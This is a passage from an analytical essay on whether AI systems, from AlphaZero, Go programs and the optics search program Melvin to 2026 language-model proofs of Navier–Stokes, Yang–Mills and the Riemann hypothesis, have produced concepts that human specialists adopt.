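at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. (If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way.) Suppose that a layer had only three numbers, and that they were (4, 1, 2) in the chosen continuation and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would then give scores of 4 and 1, so the first number might represent whatever AlphaZero was aiming for. Of all the weights that satisfy the condition, the method picks those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. As printed, the condition even allows every weight to be zero, so a working version needs an extra rule, such as a minimum gap between the scores.

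Many of the candidates found in this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

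The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept's weights more accurately than the patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 passed both filters. The novelty filter is rather indirect, because a grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is difficult to establish without a description in words, which their method doesn't provide.

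They then gave chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles on three or four concepts without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came first and which came last, and did not tell the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

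In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen (normally valued at nine points) for a bishop and a knight (six points together) and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues accept that the ingredients of the concept are familiar, but think the novelty is in combining them in positions like these.

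All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. That is hard to reconcile with their own counts, because those rises and falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors. It is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

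A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared concept examples with random positions when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned only that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already look for moves that aren't obvious. That seems reasonable, but a comparison with grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would be much more convincing. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players learned, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. In the final phase, the players often mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another.

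Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. It is evidence that the players could learn the ideas, but the researchers didn't check whether the players went on to use them in their own games.

### Go: what changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have left a record of their games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and from 2017 players could download comparable programs.

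Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each one with KataGo, a program much stronger than any person. KataGo picked its own move in the same position, and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human move was

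100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

with win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game at which the sequence of moves no longer matched any earlier game in the database. They looked at the first 60 moves and subtracted the number of the novel move from 60, so a game whose first novel move is move 10 scores 50.

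The quality of professional Go play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Novelty jumped at about the same time, although it tends to fall as the database fills with known sequences. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on the quality scale, and novel moves by 1.11. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

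The new programs fairly clearly made Go players better. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports that professionals started to improve after a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

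Players may have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, and some of them surely did memorise moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of AI much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy and retain AI solutions. But Shin and colleagues found several signs that memorising can't explain everything:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved too.
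- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, but moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.
- The rise in novelty remained when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from AI games to the record, as if those games had come before AlphaGo.

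These tests show that players did more than memorise whole games, but they don't show that players grasped general ideas. A professional can memorise a sequence of moves in one corner and use it when the rest of the board is new. That would improve their play in unfamiliar positions even if they barely understood why the sequence works. The 600,000 added moves amount to only about 10,000 games of 60 moves, probably a small part of what professionals have seen in private study.

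*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives a reason not to exaggerate how much AI has changed human play. Beheim studied 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves of each. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. He also grouped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found no new families of openings after AlphaGo. By contrast, young Japanese professionals introduced radically new openings in the early 1930s, without help from computers.

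However, a new idea may not show up in the first two moves. One well-known example is the early invasion of a corner at the 3-3 point, the third line from each edge. Teachers used to discourage it because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. Professionals took it up after they saw AI programs play it, and had to explain for themselves why the wall was worth less than they had thought. They have fully adopted the idea, since they use it in games that matter to them.

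### Quantum optics: a concept from a search program

Physicists in quantum optics have turned a program's output into a concept with a name and a theory. The program, Melvin, designs experiments by trying different arrangements of optical equipment. In *Entanglement by Path Identity*, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe a new way to entangle photons, which they discovered by analysing Melvin's output. Particles are entangled when they share a quantum state that can't be split into a separate state for each particle.

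The method uses crystals that occasionally turn laser light into a pair of photons. The simplest version for four photons has four crystals, arranged so that their outputs overlap in four paths, a, b, c and d:

| Crystal | Paths of its two photons | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | horizontal |
| 2 | b and d | horizontal |
| 3 | a and b | vertical |
| 4 | c and d | vertical |

The experimenters set the laser so that they can neglect cases with more than two pairs, and keep only the runs in which one photon arrives in each path. This can happen if crystals 1 and 2 fire together, which makes all four photons horizontal, or if crystals 3 and 4 fire together, which makes all four vertical. Any other combination puts two photons in one path and none in another. Because the paths coincide, nothing records which two crystals fired, and the photons are in a combination of both possibilities:

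(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)/√2.

The photons are now entangled, although none of the crystals produced entangled pairs. The traditional method starts with two entangled pairs and uses an optical device to remove the information about which crystal each photon came from, whereas with path identity that information never exists.

Part of the idea was old. In 1991, Zou, Wang and Mandel overlapped one path from each of two crystals, following a suggestion by Zhe-Yu Ou, but according to Krenn and colleagues nobody had investigated this as a way to create entanglement. A common existing source of entangled photon pairs also turned out to be a special case of the new method.

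Melvin examined 100 million experiments, and one of its designs produced much more entanglement than the physicists expected. They worked out why, extended the principle to more photons and more complicated states, and named it. As with TsviBT's program that prints definitions, people had to recognise what was valuable in the output, although Melvin could at least calculate what each design would produce. So most of the credit for the concept belongs to the physicists, but they might not have found it without Melvin.

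Other physicists soon picked up the idea. *Entanglement through path identification* (2017) appeared six months after the original paper, followed by *Many-Particle Interferometry and Entanglement by Path Identity* (2018). *Concurrence-Driven Path Entanglement in Phase-Modified Interferometry* (2024) still cites the concept. Some of the later work is not independent, because Anton Zeilinger co-wrote both the original paper and one of the main follow-ups, published in 2020.

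A review, *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), describes path identity as a long-neglected idea that was revived five years earlier. It lists uses in imaging, spectroscopy and quantum information, and says the concept inspired a way to represent experiments as graphs, which makes new experiments easier to design. Not all of this is due to Melvin, because physicists were already using the 1991 idea in imaging and spectroscopy before 2016. But physicists did adopt the entanglement method from Melvin, and the graphs became part of a later AI system for designing experiments.

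### Passing understanding to a person

To decide when a machine deserves credit for more than inspiration, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) distinguish three roles a computer can play in science in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. It can be a microscope that reveals what experiments can't, a muse that gives people ideas, or an agent that understands something new itself. They class the discovery of path identity as the work of a muse. They had asked dozens of scientists about discoveries made with computers and found no example of an agent, though this was before the language models discussed in the next section.

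Their idea of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands path identity can see that removing crystal 4 would destroy the entanglement, because only crystals 1 and 2 could then put a photon in every path.

Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which they consider sufficient for saying that a machine understands. The first is that it can recognise the consequences of a theory in this way and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. The second condition is circular as it stands, since a machine can't transfer understanding it doesn't have, so they add a test. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student.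 A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, the teacher understands the theory.

All three kinds of program fail this test. Melvin produced a design, but the physicists were the first to understand it, so a referee could question only the physicists. A Go program can show a player what happens after a different move, but it can't give a reason that carries over to other positions. AlphaZero gets closest, because grandmasters who studied its examples did better on new puzzles, but researchers extracted the concepts and chose the examples, and people provided every explanation. AlphaZero does better on the first condition, since it plays well in new positions, but it searches through thousands of continuations, so it is unclear whether it avoids exact calculation.

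A textbook or a set of chess puzzles can also teach people something without understanding it. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether an AI needs scientific understanding to help people gain it. The adoption test doesn't depend on the answer, because it measures only whether specialists end up with a concept they can use.

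### Concepts people cannot learn

Some valid concepts may be too hard for people to understand. Krenn and colleagues think that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. They state this as a belief, with little argument. It is also a stricter requirement than their own conditions, because if the ability to teach is only sufficient for understanding, a machine could understand something without being able to teach it.

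People can learn very difficult concepts with enough time and preparation, so failure in a short experiment is weak evidence that a concept is unlearnable. In the chess study, one concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on this concept but rejected the right move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples. The grandmaster had seen only four, so the study can't show whether more would have helped.

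People might never learn some other concepts, however long they were taught. For example, a feature of chess positions might depend on 300 small details, each with its own weight. A grandmaster could memorise the weights but couldn't add them all up during a game. If the feature predicted the winner better than any human rule, it would be a valid concept, and a program could use it easily. De Regt and Dieks's definition doesn't handle this case well, because a calculation that is long for a person may be a single step for a machine.

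Go gives some idea of how much people haven't learned. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Beheim reports that no human player has been rated above 3,900 Elo, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version. By the usual Elo formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. But some of this gap comes from computing power, which can't be taught, rather than from concepts.

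Other programs may be able to learn a concept that people can't. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the early version of AlphaZero did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This is only a first step, because success meant choosing the same move as AlphaZero, and the student was an earlier version of its teacher. A better experiment would use unrelated programs as students and count the games they won. Researchers could start with the five chess concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve, and give another group of grandmasters months to learn them.

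## Have language models produced concepts that researchers use?

Unlike AlphaZero and Melvin, large language models (LLMs) can put an idea into words, so specialists should find it easier to adopt any concepts the models form. In a 2025 online post, Cole Wyeth argued that LLMs had never done anything important and had made "precisely zero" new connections or insights in any area of science. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, doubted that the number was zero and asked for counterexamples in a post titled *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*

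Demski's own example was a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. The chemist asked a model, which gave a plausible account of the problem and suggested a change to the set-up. The change worked, and when the chemist later searched for the idea, he found no mention of it. An experiment also gave Demski a reason to expect such cases. Researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. No single training example contained that fact, so the model must have combined evidence from several examples. But people already knew where Paris was, and Demski wanted to know whether models could do the same with something nobody knew.

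The replies included few stronger examples. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported a new idea for immunotherapy from OpenAI's o1-pro, but he was a known enthusiast and nobody in the discussion could say whether the idea worked. The mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez wrote a paper in which models suggested a conjecture and a neater proof of it, but the three had already proved the conjecture themselves and had picked the neater proof out of many wrong ones.

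The best candidate was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three options each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 cards. Players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different in each feature. The most cards they can lay out without such a trio is 20. FunSearch showed that with eight features, which make 6,561 cards, the maximum is at least 512. A language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search, and a few of them produced a layout of that size. The result was new, and mathematicians already cared about the problem. However, one sceptic objected that the model was only a component of a larger system and that nothing seemed to have been built on the result.

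When asked what would count, Wyeth gave the production of conceptual knowledge as his general standard, but said he would also accept a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose. These probably looked like much the same test in 2025, but they turned out to be different. Models proved a great many open conjectures in 2026, and it is still hard to point to a concept they have produced.

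### From finding papers to settling conjectures

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He soon had to withdraw the claim, because GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had missed those papers and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

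By March 2026 models were solving math problems that no one had solved before. Terence Tao, who had been tracking the Erdős problems, put the number at 20 or 30 in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a recorded conversation. These came from the "long tail" of problems that hardly anyone had worked on. AI hadn't really helped with the ones mathematicians had already worked hard on.

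That changed in May, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Bloom had put the conjecture on a list of the ten most important Erdős problems a month earlier. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the points form a square grid with unit spacing, there are 2n − 2√n such pairs, or 19,800 for 10,000 points. Better-chosen grids have slightly more. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, no arrangement of sufficiently many points has more than n^(1+ε) pairs. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed ε, arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs exist for arbitrarily large n.

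Similar results followed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with a version of Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant (the factor by which it locally stretches volume) is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. A reader can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output.

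A counterexample like this can end decades of effort without giving anyone a new way to think. Dwarkesh Patel, who had discussed Kepler with Tao in an interview, described the unit distance disproof as a model connecting knowledge it already had. Patel isn't a mathematician, but his description fits what Tao had said in March, that AI would advance fastest where people can easily verify an answer, such as when finding an object with certain properties. Tao contrasted this with looking for a good definition or an overarching theory, where a model might generate a hundred candidates but only a human expert could give an informed opinion of them.

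### The rate of discovery

One way to judge how much these announcements matter is to look at whole fields. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took this approach in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), which looks for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026.

The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities. Published security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by 5 August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, they rose from 9 to 36 by late June. However, 12 of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws known to have been exploited also grew much more slowly than the number discovered.

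METR judged that progress in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but found this hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a submission isn't necessarily a discovery. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that had been solved with AI's help in 2026. In optimisation, it saw no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records, including the speed of training a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. METR found this puzzling because companies had announced many AI-made improvements to their own software.

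AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The data also leave out anything that companies keep to themselves. As evidence about concepts, the note has a more basic limitation, which is that every series counts flaws, solutions or records. METR itself remarks that single numbers mostly exist for problems where validation is cheap, and that scientists usually judge each other's work on qualitative grounds. The mathematics is also out of date. In August METR still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as unsolved. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these in 2000 and offers $1 million for each.)

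### Navier–Stokes: whose idea was it?

On 8 September, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that one of its unreleased models had solved one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main one is

∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **f**,

where **u** is the fluid's velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and **f** any force from outside. The problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

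The force makes the problem more approachable than it looks. Rearranging the equation gives

**f** = ∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** + ∇p − ν∇²**u**,

so a mathematician can choose an incompressible flow that blows up and then calculate the force that would produce it. The catch is that the terms on the right become enormous as the fluid speeds up, while the official problem requires **f** to stay smooth. The terms therefore have to cancel very precisely. In OpenAI's solution, they do so in a vortex that spirals inwards and gets thinner and longer as it spins faster.

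Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had the idea of attacking the problem through the force. Most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame this obstacle. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also using AI, overcame it for the simpler Euler equations, which have no viscosity. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

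OpenAI's staff also contributed. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved it, and assigned different versions of it to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related question about the Euler equations, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these to the other groups. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to a bumblebee's in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their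 use helped to improve its models.

The proof exists both as an ordinary paper and as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. The Lean code often requires stronger bounds on the derivatives of functions than the paper does, and a lemma proved under stronger conditions doesn't establish the lemma in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but people learn ideas from the paper, whose argument the computer hasn't checked.

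Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were getting little out of the solution. Early papers that cite the solution don't yet suggest otherwise. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) cites OpenAI's result to identify what remains open, which is blow-up without any outside force, and then proposes its own approach to that problem. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists OpenAI's code in its references. A citation count would include both papers, though neither is clear evidence that researchers have adopted concepts from the solution.

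Analysts would be adopting the concept if, for example, they used the vortex's way of cancelling large terms to produce blow-up in other equations. Even then, an account of the AI's contribution would have to exclude what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group corresponds to one of those problems, the success rate is about 9%. That would be far above the 1% or 2% that Tao had given for earlier tools, but the rates are only loosely comparable because the problems differed and OpenAI chose what to publish.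 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has since revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results.

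Researchers can't adopt a concept from a paper they don't understand, and the writing varies a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

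Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. The source of the questions might matter more for concepts than any of the solutions, because choosing a good question is closer to forming a concept than answering one is. A person often has to notice a pattern before they can ask about it. If the suspicion is right, OpenAI's records would show how many questions the model proposed, and mathematicians could judge whether they were good.

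Two of OpenAI's best-known results from October give some idea of how original the mathematics is. The first, which was among the 722 manuscripts, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros except some trivial ones have a real part of ½. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above ⅞. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called this a colossal shock. But Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Keating thinks people had toyed with many of these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

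The second result, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, solves the first half of another Millennium problem. It shows that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the Lean proof on 10 November, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147 pages of ordinary argument, which OpenAI hadn't yet published. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

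Keating and Witten both describe models that have pushed existing ideas much further than people had. Raemon would call this creativity, since he thinks creativity is mostly combining ideas well. It's certainly far beyond the definitions that TsviBT's program could print. But a specialist could already have found many of the key ideas behind the Yang–Mills proof in Balaban's papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

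The most important case so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary proof.

By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, so his summary of them might make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a *New York Times* report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

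Outsiders checked the proof within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the right statement and ran the proof through several separate checkers. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

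Keating's first impression was that the proof, unlike OpenAI's weaker result, does something completely different from earlier work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, written four days after the announcement, says it is too early to tell whether the proof has ideas that mathematicians can apply elsewhere. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a per cent of the original 17 million, so nearly all of those lines were unnecessary. Any new concept in the proof should be easier to find in the shorter version.

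Alpöge is rather dismissive of the argument. He thinks the hypothesis ought to be easy to prove, and that any difficulty shows mathematicians' present set-up is "just dumb at the moment" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). He expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. If he is right, the most useful concept for understanding the Riemann hypothesis may still be missing, even though Claude and Alpöge have proved it.

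The main cases from the autumn compare as follows.

| Case | What it is | What people contributed | Who checked it | Use by others so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Result, perhaps with a new method | The earlier strategy; choice of problem; passing on of ideas | Lean, but the paper's argument differs | Citations, no clear reuse of the method |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | Mostly results | Most of the problems, as far as is known | Lean, for about 42% of main results | None reported |
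| Yang–Mills existence (October) | Result | Balaban's techniques | Lean, and five physicists | None reported |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Result; new ideas possible | Choice of approach and steering | Lean community | A shorter version of the code |

### Solving problems and building theories

Mathematicians were discussing the difference between solving problems and having new ideas well before these results. Some time after October 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easier or middling questions in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. He said that models hadn't succeeded where a problem required creativity, and he doubted that they had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. His assessment of difficulty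 was badly out of date within a year.

Litt suspected that a new technique might just be a hundred old things put together in some way, and that the main thing models lacked might be time. His own ideas usually came after months of thinking about a problem, and no model could do a task that would take a person six months. OpenAI has at least supplied a lot of time, since ten thousand agents working for 88 hours ran for a combined total of about 100 years. Experts' descriptions of the Yang–Mills and weaker Riemann results also sound a lot like a hundred old things put together. But Litt wasn't sure that models lacked only time, and these results don't settle that.

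Tao was also too cautious about AI's problem-solving. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. His opinions about what a solution is worth have held up better. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he used Navier–Stokes as an example of how AI could solve a famous problem yet add almost nothing to mathematics, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). In his scenario, a company runs the whole search in private, so nobody else learns from the failures and partial results. In a lecture that summer, he asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "digesting" proofs, which includes finding the right proof of a theorem after someone has found a first one.

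Grant Sanderson, who makes the *3Blue1Brown* mathematics videos, spoke to Patel between the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). He described two ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. One was to connect two existing fields, as happened when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery met the physicist Freeman Dyson by chance. Montgomery showed him a formula about the zeros of the zeta function, and Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices, which physicists use for the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A language model knows both fields, so it shouldn't need a chance meeting to make such a connection. The other way was to build a whole theory that people need before they can ask the right question, which Sanderson called a new mountain. Fermat's Last Theorem needed two such theories, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms.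 Sanderson thought that building them was a different kind of skill from the one models had shown.

He and Patel discussed a result that was reached both with and without a major concept. School students learn a formula for solving equations that contain x². Mathematicians later found formulas for x³ and x⁴, but not for x⁵. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the formulas depend on symmetry. For example, the expression (a + b)(c + d) takes only three different values when its letters are rearranged, which makes it possible to reduce an equation with x⁴ to one with x³. No expression in five letters takes exactly three or four values, so the same method fails for x⁵. Niels Abel proved that there is no general formula for x⁵. Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion a few years later by studying the symmetries themselves, and his approach grew into group theory,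 now used throughout mathematics and physics.

Someone counting solved problems would have credited Abel and seen nothing new in Galois's work. Galois's contemporaries rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow, and mathematicians took decades to appreciate them. Bauerschmidt's reaction to OpenAI's manuscripts therefore doesn't prove that they lack good ideas. It's weak evidence either way, since most incoherent papers don't contain an idea as important as group theory.

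Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure that solving one requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude's code for the Riemann proof contains something new, and people or other models will eventually find it. If they find only familiar tools in a very long sequence, Tao was wrong about what the hypothesis required, and solving a famous problem is weaker evidence of a new concept than nearly everyone thought.

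A human attempt to prove the same theorem also allows an unusually good comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. The draft is incomplete, but his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers it credible and without major gaps. It takes a completely different approach. If it holds up, specialists will have one proof mostly by a machine and one by a person, and they can count how many ideas from each they use in other work.

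### Did the 2023 forecast hold?

The three-year period in Ben Pace's version of the forecast ended on 8 July 2026. His threshold was either a widely cited paper or use by about 10% of a field.

The forecast was correct, as far as the public record shows. By then models had disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved dozens of lesser problems, but no known concept from a language model had reached close to 10% of a field. The early 3-3 invasion in Go easily passes that threshold, but it came from game-playing programs rather than language models. The FunSearch paper may count as widely cited, but mostly for a method that people designed, not for a concept that the language model produced.

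This is a smaller success for TsviBT than it seems, because adoption is slow and only a concept from the first year or two of the period had much chance of reaching 10% by the end. A model could have had an idea as good as Galois's in June 2026 without affecting the outcome. Anyone who concluded from the forecast's success that models were far from serious mathematics would have been surprised by September.

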